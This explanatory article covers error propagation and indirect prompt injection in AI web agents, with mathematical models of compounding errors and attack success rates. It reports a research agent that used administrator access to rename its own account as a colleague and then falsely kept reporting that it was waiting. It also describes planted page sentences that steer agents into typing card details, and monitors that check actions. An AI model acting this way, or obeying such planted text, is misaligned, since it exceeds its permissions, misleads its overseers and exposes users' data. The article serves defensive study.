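# Error propagation and untrusted content in AI agents that act on web pages

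## How an agent works on web pages and what one step passes to the next

A web agent is software that carries out tasks on websites, such as finding a flight or filling in a registration form, based on a person's description in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text or images it receives. The model only produces text, so engineers connect it to a second program, the harness. The harness sends the model a web page, interprets the reply as a command such as a click, executes the command in a browser and sends back the resulting page. This repeating cycle is called the agent loop, and each pass through it is a step. A single task can take dozens of steps.

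In late 2026, most of the main products run in browsers people already use. In October, OpenAI let its ChatGPT extension for Chrome operate open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). Its separate browser, Atlas, was due to stop working on August 9 (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Anthropic's Chrome extension is available on every paid Claude plan (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*), and Google's equivalent, Gemini Spark, also works with Chrome (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). Microsoft offers Copilot Cowork in its Edge for Business browser (凤凰网, 2026, *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入*). Perplexity still has its own browser, Comet, but now charges credits for letting the agent take control (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers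 another huge reason*).

All of these products run in a loop in which each step builds on the record of earlier steps. A wrong click or a malicious sentence at step 3 can therefore still affect what the agent does at step 30.

### What the model sees of a page

Websites send browsers code, mostly HTML, which the browser turns into a tree of elements called the document object model, or DOM. A harness can pass that code directly to the model, but the code can be very long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a single form field, for a weight in kilograms, whose markup runs to more than 100 lines. Everything the model reads when it chooses an action has to fit into its limited context. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) left full page code out of its experiments partly because it quickly fills the context of many models.

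Browsers also keep a much shorter description of each page, the accessibility tree, which lists elements by role and name so that screen readers and similar tools can present the page to disabled users. According to *Region4Web* (2026), the research harness BrowserGym extracts this tree from Chrome, drops every node with no accessible content, and writes each remaining node as an indented line of text with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), a link on a wiki's home page becomes a line with the number 8, the word "link", the name "Home" and a note that the link is clickable and visible. The model can then answer with something like "click 8".

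The accessibility tree can lose information from the page. Many developers never did the extra work that full accessibility requires, as *Building Browser Agents* notes, so their sites' trees have gaps. BrowserGym also removes unlabelled wrapper elements, which collapses grouped content into a flat list, as *Region4Web* points out. On a page of air fares, that could leave the model with several identical "Select" buttons and little to show which price belongs to each.

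The alternative is a screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate whole computers and phones, uses only screenshots for its main results, because every application has a screen image but not every application exposes clean structure. However, a browser screenshot shows only the part of the page inside the window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) observes that an agent working from images may have to scroll before it can choose a button that a text-reading agent already has in its list. Many designs combine screenshots and text.

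The model may read parts of a page that a person watching the agent can't see. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). Every agent had access to text that the user had scrolled out of view. Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension also read elements that the page's code hid.

### Actions, results and the end of a run

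The usual actions are the ones a person would take. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026) lists clicking, typing, navigating, inspecting and scrolling for browser-use, an open-source harness. The harness finds the target either by an identifier, such as the number 8 above, or by a position on the screen. Either way, the page may change after the model reads it and before the harness clicks, a gap that *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) treats as a security vulnerability. In Edge, Microsoft is testing WebMCP, which lets agents use a site's functions directly, without clicks or screenshots, according to *Microsoft Edge wants to help AI bots fill out forms* (Cubbins, 2026).

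Most actions only move the agent around or collect information. A state-changing action alters something outside the agent, for example by buying a ticket, posting a message or deleting a file. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, as in an attack Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe in which a form submits itself, so typing into it is enough to send the text. Vendors take extra care with some state-changing actions. Claude still asks the user before making a purchase or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, and Google's agent hands payments back to the user. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user takes the precaution by asking ChatGPT to fill out a registration form "and stop before submitting."

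After each action, the harness returns the result, which may be a new screenshot, a new tree or an error message. Anthropic explains that Claude makes a "tool call" to read a page or open an email and receives the content as the tool's output. The model reads that output and begins the next step.

*Atomicity for Agents* describes the loop as ending when the task is complete, when the agent cannot make progress or when it decides to stop. The model usually decides this, using the same material it has used throughout the run. A harness can also end a run at a limit on steps or cost. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found failed runs in which a model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

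### The loop in symbols

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give a compact notation. Let g be the user's goal and o₀ the first observation, before the agent has done anything. At step t the model may write down some reasoning rₜ, it takes an action aₜ, and the harness returns an observation oₜ. The trajectory up to that point is the whole ordered record:

τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

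The agent then draws its next action from a policy π, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ )

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", so two runs on the same page can proceed differently. The second argument matters most for error propagation, because the policy reads the entire trajectory and not only the latest page. If a₃ was a mistake, it is part of τ₃ and every later trajectory. An agent whose policy read only g and oₜ would avoid this, but it would have no record of what it had already tried.

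Real harnesses often depart from the formula because the whole trajectory does not fit in the model's context, so they have to select what to include. The prompt printed in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) gives the model all its earlier thoughts, actions and reflections, plus the accessibility tree and an annotated screenshot of the current page. In a design like this, what remains of an earlier page is mainly what the model wrote about it. A hostile paragraph may therefore drop out of the prompt after one step, but a misreading of a page becomes hard to check once the page is gone.

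The notation also shows why an agent can declare success wrongly. Wang and colleagues define completion as a condition on the final state of the agent and its environment, but the agent observes only part of that state, through oₜ. If a confirmation page appears but the airline's server never stored the booking, the agent can report success even though the task is incomplete.

### Errors and failures

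Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, a definition they take from the engineering of dependable computers. The incorrect state can be the agent's, such as a false belief about which box is active, or the website's, such as the wrong item in a cart. A failure is an outcome that breaks the task's requirements or limits. Wang and colleagues add the term "fault" for the candidate cause of an error.

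Many errors never become failures. If the browser rejects a badly formed command, the model can correct it, which takes an extra step or two. But an agent can complete its task and still fail by breaking the limits on what it may do. Wang and colleagues count an unauthorized disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer, so an agent fails if it books the right flight but sends the traveller's passport number to a stranger along the way.

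An agent self-recovers when it fixes an error through its own later steps, without outside help. It can do this without noticing the error. Duan and colleagues imagine an agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet keeps switching between their pages before eventually picking the right one. The record doesn't show the agent diagnosing its error at any point. Measuring how often agents recover requires annotated runs.

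### How content reaches later steps

Six channels carry content forward, and they differ in how long they last and in how much of the origin they preserve.

Page text kept in context is the most direct way one step passes information to the next. The harness leaves an old observation in the record, and the model rereads it word for word at each later step.

The agent also passes information from one step to the next through its own notes, which include its plans, its to-do lists and the reasoning it writes between actions. If the model misreads a fare page and writes "checked bag included", it can rely on that note in later steps without returning to the page, and nothing in the note marks it as a guess.

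When the context fills up, the harness has the model summarize the run so far and continues from the summary. The summary can omit the words that show why a statement might be unreliable, which later steps would have needed. For example, "A banner on the page advertises free cancellation" can become "cancellation is free".

Persistent memory carries information from one task to later ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had visited a series of test pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she liked. Near the end of their experiments, they asked Comet to list all of Alice's animals, and it answered correctly using past conversations and pages. This feature is useful, but it also means that false information from a page visited last week could end up in today's answer.

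The website also carries the agent's changes from one step to the next. A filled cart, a saved draft or a changed setting will appear as fact in later observations, even if the harness has wiped the agent's context. Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would not have undone the name change.

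Messages to other agents are the last channel. In some systems, a lead agent plans and a web agent browses and reports back. The lead agent may then receive a statement about a page it has never read, and it has even less to check that statement against than the web agent does.

One statement can pass through several of these channels in turn. Wang and colleagues describe a false assumption that enters with a retrieved statement, persists in memory, passes to a second agent and finally causes a change in an outside system "that no checkpoint can undo."

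### Why text on a page can work as an instruction

Browsers keep websites apart with rules in their code. The same-origin policy, for example, stops a page from one site from reading or altering a page from another, whatever the text on the page says. A language model has no such barrier between its inputs. It receives the user's request, the developer's rules, the page and the agent's notes as one sequence, and computes its next words from all of it.

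Firefox's AI mode shows the user the prompt it builds, so the user can see page text and instructions combined. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked for a summary of a test page, Firefox put the page's text between a pair of tags, which are themselves text, and followed it in the same paragraph with a request to summarize the selection. Developers can strip suspicious text from a page and train models to give less weight to text between such tags, but this learned behavior does not always hold.

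Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in untrusted content, which comes from a source with no authority to direct the agent. The agent then follows those instructions as if its user had given them. Strictly, this is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner define prompt injection as the agent misinterpreting data as additional instructions. Anthropic uses the term for the malicious instructions themselves, whether or not they work, so a count of "injections" may include failed attempts or only successes. Anthropic reports that its newer models resist these attacks much better than its older ones, but says its measures cannot eliminate the risk.

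A useful agent cannot ignore every instruction on a web page, because many are legitimate, such as the date format a form expects or the button that leads to the next screen. Another of OpenAI's sample prompts asks ChatGPT to compare pricing pages against a list of requirements, which works only if the content of those pages affects what the agent does. The agent has to let page text inform its actions without letting it replace the goal. The difference depends on what the text means, so software cannot enforce it the way a browser enforces the same-origin policy.

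### Mistakes, misleading pages and hostile pages

Wrong content can enter a run in different ways. The model may misread an accurate page. The page may be misleading because it is out of date, badly laid out, or designed to steer customers towards the expensive option. Or the page may be hostile, written by someone who wants the agent to act against its user.

A hostile page can mislead an agent without containing instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and displays a false telephone number. The agent might well recognize the site as fake when it visits. But once the page's contents are in the chat history, the agent may lose track of which facts came from the fake site. When the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may give the attacker's number instead. A filter that looks for commands could miss such a page.

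The earlier note "checked bag included" could be wrong because the model misread the fare table, the airline forgot to update the page, or a fraudulent reseller put the words there to make a sale. In each case the note contains the same three words and moves through summaries, memory and messages in the same way. Unless the harness has recorded the note's provenance (where the statement came from), a later step cannot tell these cases apart. This is the main reason to study error propagation and prompt injection together, even though separate groups of researchers mostly work on them.

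### A flight search that went wrong

Duan and colleagues give a small example from their collection of annotated runs. The agents in that collection used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, all older than the strongest models of December 2026. In the example, an agent is searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it tries to select the departure field but selects the browser's address bar instead. At step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognizes the problem at step 5 and reopens Delta's site at step 8 to resume the query.

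The error begins with a₃. The second wrong step, a₄, is reasonable for an agent that believes the departure field is active. The agent recovered because it had evidence of the mistake, since the letters it meant to enter in a form had gone into the address bar. It also helped that those three letters affected nobody outside the browser. The detour took about five steps.

Suppose the misplaced click at step 3 had landed on a button that bought a ticket. The agent might still have noticed at step 5, but going back to an earlier page would not have returned the money. The agent would have had to cancel the booking, which is a new task with rules set by the airline, and it could have made things worse by trying again. Conventional software guards against double payment by attaching a key to each request so that the server can ignore a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes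 its request afresh each time, so the retry may differ from the original and the key may not match. They also cite agent frameworks in which an agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat payments it has already made.

Suppose instead that the click was accurate but the page carried a planted sentence telling booking assistants to enter the traveller's email address and card number in a box before searching. If the agent treated this as part of its task, it would type the details into the box it meant to use. Observation o₄ would match what the agent expected, so it would not reveal the error as it did with the address-bar slip, because the attack changed the agent's intention. An outside monitor might also miss the error if it reads the same material. Duan and colleagues write an error detector as a function of g and τₜ, and τₜ contains the planted sentence. A monitor has a better chance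 if it compares each action with the user's original words, which is how Anthropic describes the classifier that reviews Claude's actions in Chrome.

An attacker who plants a sentence on a page can also choose which step to target, and will aim for one that spends money or gives something away. An accidental mistake can fall on any step, and many steps are harmless, such as typing in an address bar.

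## Mathematical models of how errors and exposures accumulate

A web agent that takes fifty steps has fifty chances to go wrong, so even a small error rate per step can make most of its runs fail. How quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer depends mainly on whether the agent can undo an error and whether one error makes the next more likely. Researchers' mathematical models make different assumptions about these two factors, and much of the disagreement over whether language models can handle long tasks comes from using different mathematical models.

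### Errors that nobody can undo

The simplest model allows no recovery at all. The agent gets each step right with probability p, a single wrong step fails the task, and the steps are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds at another. The chance of completing T steps is then p^T. To find the longest task the agent can complete with some chosen probability s, set p^T equal to s and solve for T. The answer is the horizon:

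H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 30 steps | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon (about) | 90% horizon (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps fails almost two thirds of its hundred-step tasks. It can complete 69-step tasks half the time, but if it has to succeed nine times in ten, it can manage only about 10 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the tasks it can complete at any given success rate about ten times longer.

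### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models have no long-term future. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) applied it to tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one after another. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. On his slide, he called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

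The algebra is valid under the assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never repair an error. Under those assumptions, a 1% error rate halves the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a 0.1% rate halves it about every 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

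The size of e in LeCun's formula depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If a model adds up a column of figures wrongly but corrects the total two sentences later, its text still ends in the right answer, so the mistake never took it outside the set. If e counts only errors that nothing can repair, it could be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens in a run and succeeds half the time would have an e of about 0.000014 per token. The formula is consistent with that value, but then it no longer shows that long answers are hopeless. It doesn't establish how large e is or whether it stays constant.

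As an alternative, LeCun proposes a system that plans with a "world model", which predicts the result of each possible action. The blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* points out that a world model's errors also build up as it predicts further ahead.

For a web agent, error accumulation is better modeled per step than per token, because a clumsy phrase in the agent's reasoning doesn't change the website. The agent gets new evidence after every action, but a step can also leave it in a state it has never encountered.

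### Why unfamiliar situations make errors multiply

The p^T formula assigns every step the same chance of success, even after earlier mistakes. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, had reason to doubt this assumption long before language-model agents existed. A program that learns to steer from a good driver's recordings sees few examples of a car halfway onto the grass. If a small mistake puts the car there, the program has little training for the situation and will probably make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this as a gap between the situations in which the learner trains and the ones its own actions produce.

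Ross and Bagnell had proved in 2010 how much such a learner can lose. It errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and it falls short of the expert by at most a constant times

min(H, εH²)

in the form that Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give. Here H is the number of steps in the task, which was T above, and has nothing to do with the horizon H_s. Each step is worth at most one point.

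The square arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first error and leaves more steps to lose after it. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner then fails every later step, it loses H − t + 1 points, counting step t. With ε = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.53 points on a ten-step task and 1.97 points on a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. The loss can't exceed H, the total number of points available.

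The bound and p^T describe the same process. The chance of a run with no errors is p^T, while the bound limits how much of an average run is wasted.

A learner that can get back on track wastes less. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write μ for the most that any single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When μ is small, the loss shrinks to order

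μεH

which grows in proportion to length. The search for a Delta flight described earlier lost about five steps to a misplaced click. With μ = 5, ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 5 points, while a learner that never recovers would lose about 37.

The μεH bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. Demonstrations by an expert who rarely errs don't teach the learner what to do after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues therefore designed DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner also trains on those labels.

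Whether quadratic growth can be avoided without such help depends on further assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no learner can avoid it, even one that can question the expert. Foster and colleagues obtained linear growth from demonstrations alone, but they assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner applies one shared rule at every step. They also trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner more the less likely it thought the expert's action was. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss in performance when rewards were scaled so that long tasks counted no more than short ones. A language model uses the same network at every step, but the people whose writing it learned from are far from consistent, and Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic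 growth can return when experts are inconsistent.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability requires every wrong action to do little damage, which often fails where risks are high. This is a particular problem for web tasks because μ is a maximum, so a single button can make it large. If a site sells a non-refundable ticket with one click, even an expert who takes over after that click can't rescue the task, so μ is as large as the whole reward and the bound is too loose to be useful. The agent may still do well on such a site if it rarely errs near that button, but its average error rate won't show whether it does.

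### Putting recovery into the formula

Recovery fits easily into the compounding formula. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and u the share of errors that the agent never corrects. If only uncorrected errors ruin a task, success over T steps is about

(1 − εu)^T

An agent that errs on 2% of steps and never recovers would complete a 50-step task 36% of the time. If 67% of its errors go uncorrected, its success rate rises to 51%, and if only 45% do, it rises to 64%. The 67% and 45% figures come from annotated runs described in a later section. The 50% horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, grows from 34 steps with no recovery to 77 steps when 45% of errors go uncorrected, even though the agent still errs on 2% of steps.

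Correcting an error takes extra steps, and the agent can err on those too. If each correction adds five steps, as in the Delta example, then with u = 0.45 the average run grows from 50 steps to about 53, and the success rate falls from 64% to 62%. This effect is small, but it would matter if the agent erred more often or took longer to notice its errors.

Miranda suggests a model in which a run moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of returning at each step. If c is that chance, the probability of being on track after T steps is

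c/(ε + c) + [ε/(ε + c)] × (1 − ε − c)^T

With ε = 0.02 and c = 0.1, this settles at about 83% instead of falling to zero, however long the task is. This prediction assumes the agent can recover from every error, but a web agent can also make errors it can't undo, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Adding even a small chance of an irreversible error at each step brings back the long decline. Miranda proposes fitting both models to real success rates to see which fits better.

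All these percentages are illustrations because they treat errors as independent. Suppose an agent never errs on the easy half of its 50-step tasks and errs on 4% of steps in the hard half, for an average of 2%. Without recovery, it succeeds on 56% of the tasks, well above the 36% that the formula gives for the same average. Errors can also cluster within a run, as when one misreading leads to five wrong clicks. An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning that controlled experiments on long chains measure. Recovery isn't independent either, since an agent that misread a fare table may misread it the same way when it goes back to check.

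### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. It is constant in the p^T model. If it falls during a task, an agent that gets through the first steps will probably not fail later. The model therefore overestimates the risk of failure on long tasks when the hazard rate falls, and underestimates it when the rate rises.

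Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard rate is a good starting assumption. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on agents attempting 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. METR measured each task by how long it takes a human, so the hazard is per human-minute, not per step of the agent loop. With a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought that close enough, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can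 cause the whole task to fail, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

Humans didn't fit. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A half-life of an hour and a half would leave 0.4% by then. (Ord's own figure is 6.25%, but he gets it by halving success each time the length doubles, which is a gentler curve than a half-life.)

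In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for the way the hazard changes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. Ord estimated κ at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans, and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

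The choice of curve has a large effect on predictions away from the 50% success point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 predicts 20% success on four-hour tasks, where a constant hazard predicts 6%. But it also cuts the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to about 3. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and has a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain, which is a problem because people want that sort of reliability from an agent that has their credit card.

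The curve can also fall without any task becoming safer, because hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly easy ones. In the earlier example of an agent whose tasks are half easy and half hard, the average chance of failing at the first step is 2%. After 50 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average chance that a surviving run fails at the next step is below 0.5%. Medical statisticians know this effect well. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) shows a pooled death rate falling over time even though each patient's risk is constant, because a hidden genetic factor makes some patients die sooner. Ord acknowledged in a 2025 footnote that mixed tasks could have the same effect on his data.

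In November, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is inherent in success-by-length curves. In his model, each task has a hidden difficulty that multiplies its hazard and doesn't depend on its length. If k is the shape of the hazard within a task and κ is the shape fitted across tasks, a Weibull curve with a given κ is compatible with every k ≥ κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 could come from tasks in which the risk falls (k = 0.8), stays level (k = 1) or rises (k = 2), and more data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard, the standard fit gave κ = 0.53, which looks like a steep decline in risk.

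Hamilton's numbers may still describe the curve correctly, but a slow fall in success as tasks get longer doesn't show that agents get safer as they go.

Running each task more than once helps test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task twice in a row should equal the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult 60-minute task. If the two short attempts do better, the second half hour of the long task was riskier than the first. Zhao made this comparison with METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard. The newer release was less clear. Three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison showed signs of a rising hazard, but none of the ten strongest did when he used only tasks that METR had timed with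 real people. These models, which include o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than the strongest of December 2026.

That test assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task with the same content, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments, writing down the main checks before collecting the data. Each experiment used 100 newly generated arithmetic chains. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it had to multiply the last result by a coefficient from one list and add a coefficient from the other. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, and the model attempted each version eight times.

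The assumption failed in every experiment. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In two later experiments with the same model, the gap was between 10 and 14 percentage points. Zhao also compared chains of 48 and 96 steps with gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI, and found a gap of 31 percentage points on the first 48 steps. In one of the Qwen experiments, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

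Most of the drop for Qwen came from the longer lists of coefficients, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, they explained about half of the drop. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to the short-task level. This suggests that splitting up long jobs could help, but doing so requires a verified intermediate value, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shorter lists from that of removing the model's earlier reasoning.

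The experiments used two fairly small models and one kind of puzzle, with no tools or websites, but they show that a step can become harder because of the task around it. If something similar happens when an agent is given a longer form or a more detailed request, a per-step error rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones.

### The claim that errors grow only in proportion to length

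Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reached a more optimistic result. They studied agents that make a series of calls to outside tools, and scored each response's distortion from 0 (faithful) to 1. The score combines the share of facts that are missing or wrong with how far the wording has drifted in meaning. Cumulative distortion, D(T), is the sum of these scores over T calls. They proved that its expected value grows at most in proportion to T, and that deviations from that value are of order √T. They say this rules out "exponential failure modes".

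The proof uses the expected final distortion, updated after each call. These successive expectations form a martingale, meaning that the next change is zero on average. The proof assumes that a response's influence on later ones shrinks by a factor β at every step, so one bad response can shift the final total only by a limited amount. If each change in the expectation is at most c, Azuma's inequality implies that the total over T calls exceeds its expected value by more than c√(2T ln(1/η)) with probability at most η.

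The proportional growth is unsurprising, because a sum of T scores that are each at most 1 can't exceed T. It also doesn't answer LeCun's argument. If an agent makes an average of one error every hundred steps, its expected number of errors grows linearly with the number of steps, but its chance of completing a task that requires every step to be right falls exponentially.

The limit on deviations can also be very loose. With β = 0.7, a single chain of calls and the strongest influence the theorem allows, c is about 4.3. Over ten calls, the total could then exceed its expected value by as much as 34 at 95% confidence, although ten scores can't add up to more than 10. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues estimated a smaller correction from the data and got a limit of 9.15 for Qwen2-7B, which scored 5.26. The models they tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the tools returned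 fixed, stored answers.

The advice to re-ground the agent about every nine steps, by checking back with an authoritative source, also follows from the value of β. With β = 0.7, influence falls below 5% after ln(0.05)/ln(0.7) ≈ 8.4 steps, which rounds up to 9. With β = 0.9, it would take 29 steps. The experiments mostly used test chains generated with β set to 0.7 and recovered values between 0.68 and 0.71, so they don't show what β is for an agent on a real website.

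The assumption that influence fades can fail on a website. The agent that renamed its own account in the simulated company was still stuck 81 turns later. A wrong delivery address has little effect until the parcel ships, and then the parcel goes to the wrong place. Fan and colleagues also assume that re-grounding removes the difference between a run that went wrong and one that didn't. Rereading a page can correct a false belief about a price, but it can't undo the purchase of a wrong ticket. And because the score is capped at 1, an unauthorized payment can count for no more than a completely wrong answer about a museum's opening hours.

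The result applies best to the part of a web task where the agent only gathers information. Regular checks against the original page make sense during that part, though nine steps is only a rough guide. The agent should also check before any state-changing action, regardless of the step count.

### The same arithmetic for attacks

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the compounding formula works in the attacker's favour. If each hostile page has a probability q of making the agent do what it wants, the chance that at least one of n such pages succeeds is

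1 − (1 − q)^n

If each hostile page has a 1% chance of succeeding (q = 1%), the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%, the complement of the 37% success rate in the first table. Halving q to 0.5% lowers that chance to 39%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is therefore weak protection for an agent that meets hundreds of them.

Most pages aren't hostile, however. If h is the share that are, the chance of a successful attack over n pages of any kind becomes

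1 − (1 − hq)^n

Suppose one page in a thousand is hostile and q is again 1%. An agent that opens 100 pages then has a 0.1% chance of falling for an attack, and one that opens 10,000 has a 9.5% chance. A vendor with a million users, each of whose agents opens 100 pages, should expect about a thousand successful attacks. A risk that is small for each user can therefore be a serious problem for the vendor. Both values are invented, and later sections give measured attack rates.

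Under these assumptions, ordinary mistakes are more likely than attacks to make a single task fail, though they usually do less harm. The 50-step agent that leaves 45% of its errors uncorrected fails 36% of the time because of its own errors, while attacks from 50 pages add only 0.05%.

In practice, neither h nor q is constant. Attackers put their text where agents are likely to read it, such as product reviews or incoming email, so h depends on the task. The attempts aren't independent either. Suppose the success rate is 1% because one attack text in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. An agent that meets a single text a hundred times then has a 1% chance of falling for it, while an agent that meets a hundred different texts, drawn at random from a large pool, has a 63% chance of falling for at least one. The average success rate in a test would be the same in both cases. When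 success rates vary between situations, the formula overstates the risk for an agent that keeps meeting the same one.

When a model repeats the same task, its runs can succeed or fail together more often than chance would predict. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, which found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Those tasks contained no attacks, but a model that reacts consistently to a coding problem may well react consistently to a sentence planted by an attacker.

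Other kinds of dependence make matters worse. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can rewrite the text and try again, so q may rise with each try. Hostile text that stays in the context may succeed at any later step, and if it reaches persistent memory, it may succeed in later tasks too. Users of the same product also share a model, so an attack that works on one user will often work on many. The thousand successful attacks expected for the vendor may therefore come all at once, after months with none.

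## Controlled experiments on long chains of simple steps

When an agent fails a long web task, it can be hard to tell whether it didn't know how the site worked, chose a bad plan, or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. To study the third cause separately, experimenters give the model the full plan and every fact it needs, and they choose steps so easy that it almost never gets one wrong in isolation. If the model still fails when it has to do many of these steps in a row, neither missing knowledge nor bad planning can explain the failure. These experiments also test whether the error rate stays constant from step to step, as the compounding formula assumes.

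### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The dictionary stayed in the context, and the words served as the plan. In the basic version, the model had to reply with only the total, with no written reasoning.

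The experiments used two measures of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A run with one mistake therefore counts as a failure in task accuracy from then on, but the mistake lowers turn accuracy only on the turn where it happens.

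All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this test, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, though a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would also have brought task accuracy down to about 50% by turn 15.

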